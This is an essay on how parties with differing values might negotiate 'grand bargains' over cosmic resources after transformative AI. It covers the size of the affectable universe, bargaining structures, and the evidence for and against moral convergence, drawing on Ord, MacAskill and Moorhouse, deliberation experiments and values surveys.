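# Grand bargains and compromise over cosmic resources after transformative AI

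## What would be divided, and what a grand bargain means

In a grand bargain over cosmic resources, parties who disagree about what is valuable would agree on who may use the matter, energy and space beyond Earth, or on who may decide how they are used. No one has tried to negotiate one. Philosophers and AI researchers are interested in the idea because of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI might be able to direct the settlement of other stars and galaxies, and it might arrive long before people agree on how to use them. The literature consists mostly of essays and simple models from 2025 and 2026, which build on older work about bargaining and about trade between moral views. Most of its claims are supported by argument, with little data.

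### How much there is

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how much of the universe we could ever affect. The expansion of space is speeding up, so a light signal that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that now lies more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything inside that distance the affectable universe. Using a density of 0.0009 galaxies for each cube of space a million light years on a side, Ord gets 17.5 billion galaxies and rounds up to 20 billion because the count is uncertain. These galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. An equal split among ten billion people would give each person two galaxies, or a hundred billion stars on the low estimate.

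Ord's total of 20 billion galaxies is an upper limit. Spacecraft travel more slowly than light, and the volume they can reach shrinks with the cube of their speed, so at a tenth of light speed a civilisation could reach only a thousandth as much matter. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a blog essay by a self-described non-physicist, puts the reachable share at 72 percent for probes at nine tenths of light speed, but starts from a lower total of 1 to 10 billion galaxies. The expansion of space also slows an unpowered probe, which according to Ord can cut its range by as much as half, leaving an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. Dark matter and thin intergalactic gas make up some 98 percent of all matter, and nobody knows how to use either. All of these figures assume the standard model of cosmology, which could be wrong. Still, even a thousandth of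 Ord's total would be 20 million galaxies, so these corrections hardly change the kind of problem this is.

There is also no physical need to hurry. The expansion of the universe puts about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, or about one in five billion of those now reachable. Ord estimates that waiting 50 million years would shrink the reachable volume by 1 percent.

The pressure to decide comes from technology. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a star-spanning civilisation could launch a settlement of the whole reachable universe relatively easily. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* imagines probes of around 50 tonnes that build a civilisation from local materials on arrival, with a hundred or a thousand aimed at each galaxy because most would fail. Even trillions of launches would use only about 0.1 percent of the Sun's output over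 a few thousand years. The Sun therefore supplies enough energy, but humanity lacks the engineering skill and labour to build industry on that scale. Advanced AI might supply both. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophy paper, suggests that widespread settlement could come soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

The same paper gives a reason to think the first division of space might also be the last. Star systems may be defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to seize, because attackers must cross enormous distances and defenders can hide behind dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, whoever arrives first will keep what they have more or less forever, unless they choose to trade it. This is a conjecture about warfare between spacefaring civilisations, which no one has observed,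 but if it's even fairly likely, the people alive when settlement begins will face a practical decision about who gets what.

### Where the two phrases come from

The phrases "grand bargain" and "existential compromise" appear together in an argument about priorities. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), a January post on the Effective Altruism Forum that summarises *Beyond Existential Risk*, argues against Maxipok, a rule of thumb proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under this rule, people who want to do impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule makes most sense if possible futures fall into two clusters, near-worthless and extremely good, with little in between, and if nothing we do can move the future outside those clusters. MacAskill and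 Assadi reject this assumption, which they call Dichotomy.

In one of their cases, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioweapons from 1 percent to zero, but would lock in authoritarian controls that make all later civilisation 5 percent less valuable. If a surviving, free civilisation has a value of 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it, yet someone following maxipok would still choose the world government.

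Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and that the two authors had chosen a stronger form of Dichotomy than Bostrom would probably have accepted. He finds a weaker form more plausible: *most* things that could become locked in and lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. He allowed for exceptions and mentioned one, a universe split fifty-fifty between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that doesn't. Both sides of this dispute therefore agree that the future can have an intermediate value if parties divide the universe.

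In another comment under the post, the writer hoped that "some grand bargain/existential compromise" might still be possible if people do not broadly agree to use resources in the best way. The writer is almost certainly Jordan Arel, since the comment describes "deep reflection" as the writer's own term and Arel has written a series of essays under that name. Deep reflection means a comprehensive inquiry into what humanity should do with its future, carried out before anyone does it. The writer claims that, if humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the vast majority of future value depends on whether this inquiry happens and what percentage of resources people then use as it recommends.

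Arel reasons that a great many considerations bear on the value of the future, and that a mistake on even a few of them might bring it close to zero, so anything not guided by thorough reflection would probably go to waste. Arel presents this as an intuition. The reasoning also leaves out whether the process of reflection gets the right answer, a third factor that seems at least as important as the other two. A reflection could take place, win control of a third of the galaxies, and fill them with something worthless.

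Neither "grand bargain" nor "existential compromise" has a settled definition. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, uses "existential compromise" for almost any positive-sum arrangement that keeps different groups content while the world makes progress, and may not have coined the term. "Grand bargain" is an old diplomatic phrase, and a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies it to a possible deal between the United States and China. Here, a *grand bargain* means one broad agreement among parties with different values that settles how they share cosmic resources, or the right to decide about them. An *existential compromise* is a grand bargain whose terms determine much of the long-run value of the future, and in which each party accepts less than its ideal to avoid losing nearly everything.

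### Why a share is worth having

One might think that a small share of the universe is a poor consolation for someone who believes that only the best use of resources counts for much. MacAskill and Assadi's argument implies the opposite. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the hypothesis that the best use of resources produces more than a thousand times as much value, per unit, as other likely uses do on average. The authors are agnostic about whether it's true. Suppose it is, just barely, and suppose that 10 percent of resources go to the best use while the remaining 90 percent go to uses worth a thousandth as much per unit. The future then achieves

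0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.1009,

or about 10.1 percent of its possible value. Nearly all of that comes from the small share. Raise the share to 11 percent and the total rises to about 11.1 percent, so each extra point of resources is worth almost a full point of value. If the other uses were half as good as the best one, the same 10 percent share would give a future at 55 percent of its potential, and an extra point would add only half a point. The more extreme one's view of the best use, the more a marginal galaxy matters.

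The sum assumes that value adds up across galaxies and that nobody makes anything bad. The second assumption is more worrying. If 5 percent of resources went to producing things as bad as the best things are good, and 85 percent to the nearly worthless uses, the total would drop from 10.1 percent to about 5.1 percent. A bargain that divides territory without limiting how its owners use it could therefore lose a good part of what it gains.

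Another reader of the post objected that if space were divided among vast numbers of groups, the average across millions of territories would hardly vary from one future to the next, so the only thing left to care about would be surviving long enough to divide space at all. Averaging does remove the effect of luck, but the average still depends on the rule for handing out territory. In the example above, a rule that gives twice as much to people who will use it well nearly doubles the average, however many territories there are. It is fair to ask whether anyone today can influence that rule.

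### What any such bargain has to specify

A grand bargain needs parties, which could include living people, states and companies, and perhaps AI systems with aims of their own. The parties also need to know what they are dividing, which might be galaxies, energy, or votes in some body that makes the decisions later.

They also need a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Suppose two parties have equal chances of winning a struggle that would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each can expect half of the remaining 80 percent, so the disagreement point is 40 percent for each. If both care only about their expected share, any split that gives each of them more than 40 percent, such as 50–50 or 58–42, is better for both than fighting. The 20 percent they save is what they bargain over. Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that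 agents with different values who compete for power may each do better, in expectation, by compromising than by fighting for the whole prize. A party that is confident of winning has a higher disagreement point and will ask for more.

The parties next need a division rule, which could be equal shares per person. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions a less appealing possibility, that groups get territory in rough proportion to their power when settlement begins, which might well happen without any rule. The parties then need a way to enforce the agreement, because a promise about galaxies has to outlast the people who made it by billions of years. Last, they need terms for revising the deal in case they learn something that makes it look unwise.

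Arel's 2025 essay roughly sketches an existential compromise. Anyone who wants a comfortable, fairly modest utopia is guaranteed one indefinitely. Meanwhile deep reflection goes ahead, and nobody may leave the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until it finishes and people can make an informed collective decision. The sketch specifies the parties (everyone), a guaranteed minimum and a temporary ban. It doesn't specify a disagreement point, a rule for dividing what lies beyond the minimum, or who would stop a ship from leaving, and a state that expected to win a race for the stars would want to know all three before signing.

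### Who wants how much

Arel thinks such a deal could work because most people are "satisficers", who are content once they have enough. Whether that's right depends on the shape of people's preferences, and two shapes matter most.

Preferences are *linear* if twice the resources are worth twice as much, without limit. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible to exist has linear preferences, since two galaxies can support twice as many lives as one. *Stratified Utopia* describes such values as scaling with resources "without a saturation point". Preferences are *satiable* if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost fully. Someone who wants a long, healthy life on a peaceful Earth, with friends and family nearby, has satiable preferences, and a second galaxy would add almost nothing for them.

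The same person can have both. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses people whose utility has the form U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves, y is what they spend on moral aims, f flattens out and g stays roughly linear. Suppose someone receives an equal share, which is a hundred billion stars, and has f(x) = 100 ln x and g(y) = y, with x and y measured in stars. One more star is worth 100/x to them if they spend it on themselves and 1 if they spend it on their moral aims. So they keep about a hundred stars, a billionth of their share, and devote the rest to their moral aims.

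The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. At cosmic scale, linear preferences determine how people would use almost all of their resources, even if they feel those preferences only weakly. These preferences aren't necessarily for what is actually good. The paper's examples include endless temples to a favoured god, and a person who collects cosmic resources the way others collect stamps.

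### The main positions

Some writers expect full convergence, in which most people with power come to hold the correct moral view, or at least the same one, and act on it, leaving little to bargain about. Others expect deep disagreement to last, and many of them think that few possible futures are near-best and that a divided civilisation would probably not reach one. Those who favour trade would divide resources according to what each side wants most. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that the most likely route to a mostly great future combines some form of trade or compromise with partial convergence, in which people with only a minority of the power come to hold the right view and act on it. Others favour pooling resources to provide goods that many people value for moral reasons. Arel and others want everyone to agree on a process of reflection first and decide the allocation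 later. Sceptics either reject a bargain that would give galaxies to those whose values they find abhorrent, or doubt that whoever holds the most power would need to offer one.

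## The view that reflection will bring values together

A grand bargain would have little to settle if nearly everyone with power came, on reflection, to want the same future. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a newsletter summary of *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill says he was surprised by how many people expect some version of this, including people who doubt that there are objective moral truths. People who expect this also tend to think that even if one person ruled the whole world, there would be quite a good chance of a near-best future, because the ruler would work out what is good, come to care about it and bring it about.

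Forethought sets a demanding standard for convergence, requiring people to agree, be right, and act accordingly. A weaker standard is enough for judging whether the parties will need to bargain, because people can want the same thing without being right. If everybody wanted to fill the galaxies with the same worthless thing, the future would be a disaster, but there would be little to negotiate about. So an argument that fails to show that people will find the truth may still show that they will have little need to bargain.

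### Advisers who correct our mistakes

Much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from errors in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Superintelligent advisers should be very good at resolving both kinds of disagreement. They might also do moral philosophy far better than we can. Forethought quotes Bostrom's comparison of our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. With enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, relies on a similar hope that reflection will bring values together.

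Some evidence suggests that better information brings people's views closer together. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a study in which accurate charts of public opinion increased agreement across party lines. People had been wrong about what their opponents believed, and the charts corrected these mistakes without including arguments for any position.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a more active kind of help in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member first wrote an opinion privately. A language model drafted many possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these predictions to simulate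 an election and pick a winner. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

Tessler and colleagues measured shifts in opinion by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of an issue from the percentage on the other, so a group that splits 80–20 scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, as if four people in every hundred had moved from the smaller side to the larger. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. In 75 other groups, members only read and rated one another's opinions, and their scores didn't change, so the mediation seems to have mattered. The team also held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population and found some sign of a shared shift on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for instance, rose from 60 to 75 percent,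 while views on Brexit didn't change.

An adviser that only asks questions can also help a group's opinions converge. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes reflecting on a policy with a neutral chatbot, reflecting on it alone in writing, or watching an irrelevant video. They then discussed the policy in groups of three. Discussion narrowed the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the video, 0.45 after solitary writing and 0.56 after the chatbot. Before the discussion, though, the people who had reflected alone held slightly more extreme positions than those who had watched the video. This counts somewhat against the view that people would come to agree if each of them reflected privately for a long time.

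Better conversations also don't always change what people want. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested ways for one person in a divisive online conversation to phrase their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but their policy positions did not change.

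These experiments suggest that AI can help people agree somewhat more about public policy, but it's hard to extrapolate from them to agreement about how to divide galaxies. The participants had under an hour or so per session, lived in the same country, and discussed questions that mix facts and values, so a change of position could reflect a change in either. Simulated reflection raises a further problem. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI agents, each given a human participant's starting beliefs, agreed more than the human groups they were meant to reproduce. If people used simulations like these to learn what they would conclude on reflection, some of the apparent convergence might come from the simulator.

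Forethought's main reply is that people who make no errors can still start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways, so they can reach very different conclusions. People may also choose to limit their reflection. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, rather than whether it's mistaken. Someone devoted to a religion could use a superintelligence in the same way.

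People may also decline to act on what they learn. Suppose you're buying your partner a birthday present and suspect that, after long ethical reflection, you would no longer think their interests deserved special weight. You would probably buy the present anyway. Forethought suspects that most people today would dismiss the question of what is good in itself as confused, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealised self alien. This is a guess about attitudes, and a patient adviser might change them. But an argument that would persuade you after a million years of enhanced thought might not persuade you this year, just as a lecture on online privacy would not have persuaded a Sumerian priest. If the parties divide space soon after advanced AI arrives, only arguments that persuade them by then will affect the division.

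### Values that have already moved together

Most people already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Over the last few centuries, much of the world has also turned against slavery and towards democracy and equal rights for women. The World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries about their beliefs since 1981, partly fits this pattern. As countries industrialise and then develop knowledge economies, people tend to put less weight on tradition and survival and more on secular reasoning and self-expression. Perhaps more wealth and education will move everyone's values further in the same direction.

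The best recent evidence that moral opinion is moving in a common direction comes from Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*. They used the World Values Survey and other long-running surveys to track opinion on 33 moral questions across 94 societies. They then divided the societies randomly into two halves and compared how opinion had changed in each. Across 300 random splits, the correlation between the halves ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. When opinion on an issue moved quickly in one half, it usually moved quickly in the same direction in the other.

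Strimling and colleagues explain this with a model of argument. Appeals to harm, fairness and liberty persuade nearly everyone, while appeals to loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly moral conservatives. Suppose 1,000 moral liberals are evenly split on an issue, and each hears one argument for the other side. If a tenth of listeners normally change their minds, but only a twentieth abandon the opinion that appeals to fairness and liberty support best, then 50 people move to that opinion and 25 move away. Among 1,000 conservatives in the same position, 50 move each way. But in the next round everyone hears the favoured opinion slightly more often, so conservatives begin to drift towards it too. In the model, the opinion eventually spreads through every society, though more slowly where there are more conservatives. Across the 33 questions, the opinions the model favours did tend to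 gain ground, with a correlation of 0.63.

The one clear exception was the question of whether immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Arguments from fairness strongly favour equal rights, but the odds of a person supporting them fell by about a fifth per decade. Of all the questions in the study, this may be the closest to the one a grand bargain raises, since both are about whether outsiders should get an equal share.

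Countries' values can also move in the same direction while growing further apart. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Jackson and Medvedev analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, puts the overall increase at 28 percent. The increase was 141 percent for the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable.

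The two findings are compatible, as Canada and Hong Kong show. Between about 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality on a scale from zero to one rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both became more accepting, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Optimists could reply that Canada will reach the top of the scale and Hong Kong will catch up. There is some slight evidence for this. Among 33 countries with answers from three successive decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but they did not clearly move further apart in the 2010s. On other questions, countries have moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent.

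Talhelm suggests that modernisation sometimes gives people the means to live by values they already have, so groups that begin with different values grow further apart as they get richer. His own evidence comes from China, where regions that historically grew rice tend to be more collectivist than regions that grew wheat, perhaps because rice farmers had to share irrigation and labour. The correlation between rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as households with three generations, rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, while income per person grew about a hundredfold. China has only some thirty provinces, so this is weak evidence by itself. Talhelm also grants that modernisation has made countries more alike in some ways, most clearly by lowering birth rates. Still, advanced AI could widen differences in values, because it would give people far greater means to live by the values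 they have.

Even if values have converged in the past, whether they continue to do so depends on why they converged. Forethought lists several explanations under which the trend would not continue. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. They may suit an economy that depends on educated workers, an advantage that could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Or countries and groups may conform because others penalise them if they don't. For example, the president of the Mormon Church announced in 1890, under heavy pressure from the United States government, that he had received a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A group that controls its own galaxy would face much less pressure of this kind.

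Past moral progress also relied heavily on mistreated people speaking up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds never to complain. Beings who are never created can't protest either, so protest can't help decide how many lives to create, which might be the biggest question about how to use space.

Today's agreement about health and wealth may also be shallow, because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasant experience makes a life good will support curing malaria, and so will someone who thinks that getting what one wants does. But if both had the technology to build ideal lives, the first might choose a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider close to worthless. Forethought compares us to people who have all walked ten metres from the same spot. They're bound to be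 near one another, but if they walk a hundred miles, small differences in direction will leave them far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same destination, which believers in convergence deny. But it does show that being close together now is poor evidence of such a pull.

### More wealth than anyone could want for themselves

A different argument for convergence starts from self-interest. As people get richer, spending more on themselves soon benefits them little, while the value of spending on others falls much more slowly. At some level of wealth the two become equally attractive, and above that level people would spend every extra dollar on others.

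Suppose people would rather give money away than spend it on themselves once they have $10 million. Someone with $5 million gives nothing away, someone with $20 million gives half, and someone with a billion gives 99 percent. After transformative AI, people might be millions of times richer than they are now, so even those with a faint wish to do good would devote almost all their wealth to it.

If this described people well, it should already apply to billionaires. Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*, reports that fewer than 3,800 billionaires hold $15.1 trillion between them. If each kept $10 million, they would keep about $38 billion in total, or a quarter of one percent of their wealth. If each kept $100 million, they could still give away more than 97 percent.

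They give far less. Forethought uses a slightly higher figure for billionaires' total wealth, about $16 trillion, and assumes a return of 5 percent a year after inflation. At that rate, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing the original sum. They actually give about $50 billion, or roughly 6 percent of that income and 0.3 percent of their wealth. Other estimates are also low. Fortune (2025) reported that American billionaires had publicly given or pledged around $185 billion over ten years, equal to 3.25 percent of the $5.7 trillion they held. Even the 25 most generous donors in the United States have given only 14 percent of their combined wealth over their lifetimes, according to The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers*.

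MacKenzie Scott is one exception, having given away 46 percent of her net worth (Fortune, 2026). The figures are also a somewhat unfair test of the argument, because a billionaire who gives away nearly everything drops out of the count, and people who become that rich may care about money more than most. Some may plan to give later. But the research firm behind Gioino's figures expects billionaires to leave $6.6 trillion to their spouses and children over the next decade. That averages $660 billion a year, about thirteen times what they now give to charity. Great wealth probably does not reliably make people generous, at least at the levels anyone has reached so far.

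A more fundamental weakness of the argument is its assumption that enough wealth would satisfy all of people's self-interested desires. Some have no limit. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many happy copies of themselves as possible. Someone else may want a larger galactic art installation than a rival has, and if the rival also wants the larger one, no amount of matter will satisfy both.

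A person with two linear wants will spend nearly everything on the stronger one. In the earlier example, a person had a hundred billion stars and valued each star spent on moral aims at 1. If this person also values each star full of copies of themselves at 1.1, they will spend nearly all the stars on copies and none on moral aims, even though they care about the two almost equally. Advanced technology is likely to offer many new things that people could want linearly.

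Ideology can also produce linear preferences, and people who use their galaxies to spread a creed might sincerely regard this as altruism. So abundance gives little reason to expect different people's linear preferences to match. If they don't, wealth will end disputes over food and housing, but people will still compete for galaxies.

### Patient people end up with more

Altruists may come to own more of the world without persuading or coercing anyone. Most people prefer to consume now rather than later. Someone who cares equally about people at all times has more reason to save, because invested money can help more people in the future. If altruists save more than others, or have more children who hold their values, their share of wealth will grow.

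The effect can be strong. Suppose patient altruists own 1 percent of all wealth, investments return 5 percent a year, and the altruists reinvest everything. Everyone else spends four fifths of their returns, so their wealth grows by 1 percent a year. The altruists would own half of all wealth after about 118 years and 99 percent after another 118. If investments returned 30 percent a year and saving rates stayed the same, they would own half in about 23 years.

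Saving, though, favors the patient, and altruism is only one reason to be patient. A miser who wants to own as many galaxies as possible in a million years will also reinvest, as will a disciplined religious order or an AI system with some odd long-term goal. Altruists are at a disadvantage because they may give money away to meet urgent needs, and that money then stops compounding for them. Scott's generosity has presumably done a lot of good, but it has also reduced the share of the world's wealth that she controls.

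On the first set of numbers, patient altruists would own very little if people divided up space thirty years from now, and that division could be permanent if space is defence-dominant. Patience may also be a mistake, because the correct moral view might give future benefits less weight. That would not stop patient people from becoming the majority owners. There would be less need to bargain if they all had the same goals, but saving would not itself give them shared goals.

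### Pooling what we know about the good

One reader of MacAskill and Assadi's essay against maxipok made a more theoretical argument about people who want the good *de dicto*. Such people want to do whatever is in fact good and would change their plans if they learned they were wrong about it, whereas someone who simply wants to help the poor would carry on regardless.

According to this argument, people who want the good de dicto are unsure which moral theory is true, so each spreads their confidence over several theories. If they are rational, they will treat one another's opinions as evidence. Agreement theorems show, roughly, that people who start with the same prior probabilities can't knowingly go on disagreeing once each is fully aware of the other's current probabilities. As these people share what they know, their confidence in the various theories should converge, and so should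 their opinions about which futures are best, whether or not those opinions are right. The commenter added that this only works for aims de dicto. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, they can share all their information and still want different things.

This argument is the most interesting, partly because it would eliminate bargaining among such people without assuming that anyone finds the moral truth. Its weak point is that it assumes shared priors, which include agreement about what counts as evidence for what. Two people might each give a moral theory a 50 percent chance of being true, then learn that almost everyone recoils from one of its implications. One thinks this reaction is four times as likely if the theory is false, and lowers the probability to 20 percent. The other thinks people would recoil whether or not the theory is true, and stays at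 50 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same information. After three independent discoveries of this kind, the first would be at about 1.5 percent and the second still at 50 percent.

In science, people with different priors usually end up agreeing because experiments keep producing results that everyone interprets in nearly the same way. Whether ethics has similar evidence depends on whether there are moral facts and how we could detect them. A more general argument against convergence rests on the same question.

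Even complete agreement about the probabilities might not settle what to do with the galaxies. If everyone is 60 percent confident in one theory and 40 percent confident in another, some will want to use all the galaxies as the likelier theory recommends, and others will want to divide them 60–40 as a hedge. The argument also applies only to people who want the good de dicto. If they hold a tenth of the power, then at best they will form a single party that has to bargain with others who hold nine tenths and want something else.

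## The view that deep disagreement will last

People who share all their information and reason well may still want different things from the galaxies. MacAskill (2025) makes the fullest case for expecting this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with the philosopher Fin Moorhouse. One essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, argues that on most moral views only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. *Convergence and Compromise* then argues that reflection probably won't lead most people to the same narrow range. A grand bargain depends on both claims, because if a wide range of futures came close to the best one, people could disagree about a lot and still be content with what others did with their galaxies.

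### A narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. They set extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could realistically reach at 1. A future is worth 0.6 if it is exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. They call a future above 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 "near-best".

On this measure, it isn't obvious that the target is narrow. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, there is no war, and nature has recovered. Most of us would not swap this world for a coin flip between extinction and something even better, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could still score far below 0.5.

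A future society might have serious flaws that its inhabitants don't notice. They might own digital minds as property and give them much worse lives than they could have had. Or they might give digital minds the vote, and soon find that these outnumber humans and care about nothing that humans value. On some views about population, a small society wastes nearly all the value available, while on others adding vast numbers of barely happy people would be a mistake. Some environmentalists would want to keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, which many others would consider a colossal waste, so no policy would avoid a serious mistake on all of these views.

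The target will be especially narrow if the things that make a future good multiply instead of adding up. Suppose value is the product of five factors, each scored from 0 to 1: population, happiness, freedom, variety and the treatment of digital minds. A future that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.9^5, or 0.59. A future that scores 0.1 on the treatment of digital minds and 0.9 on the rest still averages 0.74, but it is worth only 0.07. A future that scores 0.74 on everything has the same average but is worth 0.22, more than three times as much.

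In a toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill draw five such scores at random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average future is worth (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. A future better than 75 percent of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9 percent of them is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures are worth at least 0.24.

These numbers depend heavily on drawing the scores independently. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also make good decisions about population and freedom. If the five scores were always equal, the average future would be worth 1/6, more than five times as much, and about 13 percent of futures would reach half the value of the best. Nobody knows how closely such factors are correlated or how many there are, so the model can explain how the target could be narrow but can't be used to estimate how narrow it is.

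Linear views are hard to satisfy even without this model. Scale matters on these views, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left everything else empty would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Linear views also tend to favour one use of matter. If value adds up across regions of space, some arrangement produces the most value for the resources it takes, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. It might be the size of a planet, or a computer the size of a sugar cube that has a single blissful experience. If nearly everything else is less than half as efficient, most of the matter in a mostly great future has to go to this arrangement or something very like it.

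There is little evidence on whether the best uses are so much better than the others. In one survey that MacAskill cites, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of a stimulus seems to grow only with the logarithm of its physical strength, which suggests that the extremes might not be so extreme. Neither finding is strong evidence about minds that have not been built yet.

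Putting a ceiling on value might avoid this problem, but probably only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes rather than to the value of the whole universe. Distant aliens may already contribute so much value that humanity can change the total only slightly, and even a curve that levels off is almost straight over such a small range.

Such a view also needs a rule for counting bad things. Suppose it counts good and bad separately, capping the good at 1 and the bad at −1, and that a single star system of happy people is worth 0.5 and one of misery −0.5. A civilisation that fills 10^22 star systems with happiness and one with misery then scores almost 1 for the good and −0.5 for the bad. Its total is just under 0.5, so one bad star system stops it from being mostly great. If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the cap, that one star system hardly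 matters. But then a universe in which millions of galaxies of misery exactly cancel out millions of galaxies of happiness is worth 0, and adding one more happy star system raises its value to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a view like this makes a mostly great future easy to reach, but find it implausible.

Moorhouse is a little more generous in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where he answers readers' questions. He thinks some modest outlooks are "not totally doomed", such as wanting your own neighbourhood to be as you like it and everywhere else to be free of moral horrors. People with this outlook can accept others' strange values, as long as somebody can guarantee that there will be no such horrors.

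Even if the best future is a narrow target, people may still hit it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight. People are more likely to miss the best future if they don't aim at it, or if they each aim at a different one.

### Why agreement today is weak evidence

Some moral disagreements are already very deep. Someone who believes that abortion is killing counts more than 70 million deaths a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Many religious believers think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. People agree about health and wealth, but that agreement may not last once both are plentiful.

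Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists begin with curing easily treatable diseases and ending extreme poverty, so they can work together for a long time. Eventually, though, the next step on one list rules out the next step on the other. A grand bargain would mostly be about these later steps, since a civilisation able to settle galaxies should already be able to carry out the earlier ones.

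In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a split of this kind that is already appearing. Some people think a great future must remain recognisably human. They would find a universe run by AI successors empty, even if the successors reflected carefully and did nothing cruel. Others think a great future must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe and could be allies until that danger has passed.

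Past moral progress can hide similar disagreements. Total utilitarians think a world is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so for them the fall in family size over the last two centuries is arguably an enormous loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each, more than a billion people might now live in the United States. Few people who celebrate the moral change of this period would count the smaller population against it.

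Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk on a plane, with each person's outlook beginning at the same point. An outlook's expected distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection takes a person ten times as far on average. The expected distance between two people is √2 times as large as one person's expected distance from the start.

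This result assumes that nothing draws people's values back together. Someone who walks along a line in random one-metre steps will typically be about 100 metres from where they started after 10,000 steps. But if something pulls them a tenth of the way towards a fixed point before each step, they will typically be only about 2.3 metres from that point, however long they walk. So a fairly modest pull towards the same point would keep everyone's values close together, if anything could exert one.

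### If there are moral facts

Moral realism is the most obvious reason to expect people to agree eventually. It holds that there are facts about what is valuable that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so careful thinkers might discover the same moral facts, much as mathematicians who have never met can prove the same theorem. Forethought agrees that realism makes shared moral beliefs more likely. But if moral facts don't depend on us, they may have little to do with what we want. The correct view might be that we should fill the galaxies with minds quite unlike ours, having experiences we can't imagine, and people might accept this and still do something else.

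Whether people would act on a shared view of what is good depends partly on how moral beliefs motivate them. Externalists think you could sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. If externalists are right, people could agree about what is good and ignore it, just as many people think they should give more to charity but don't.

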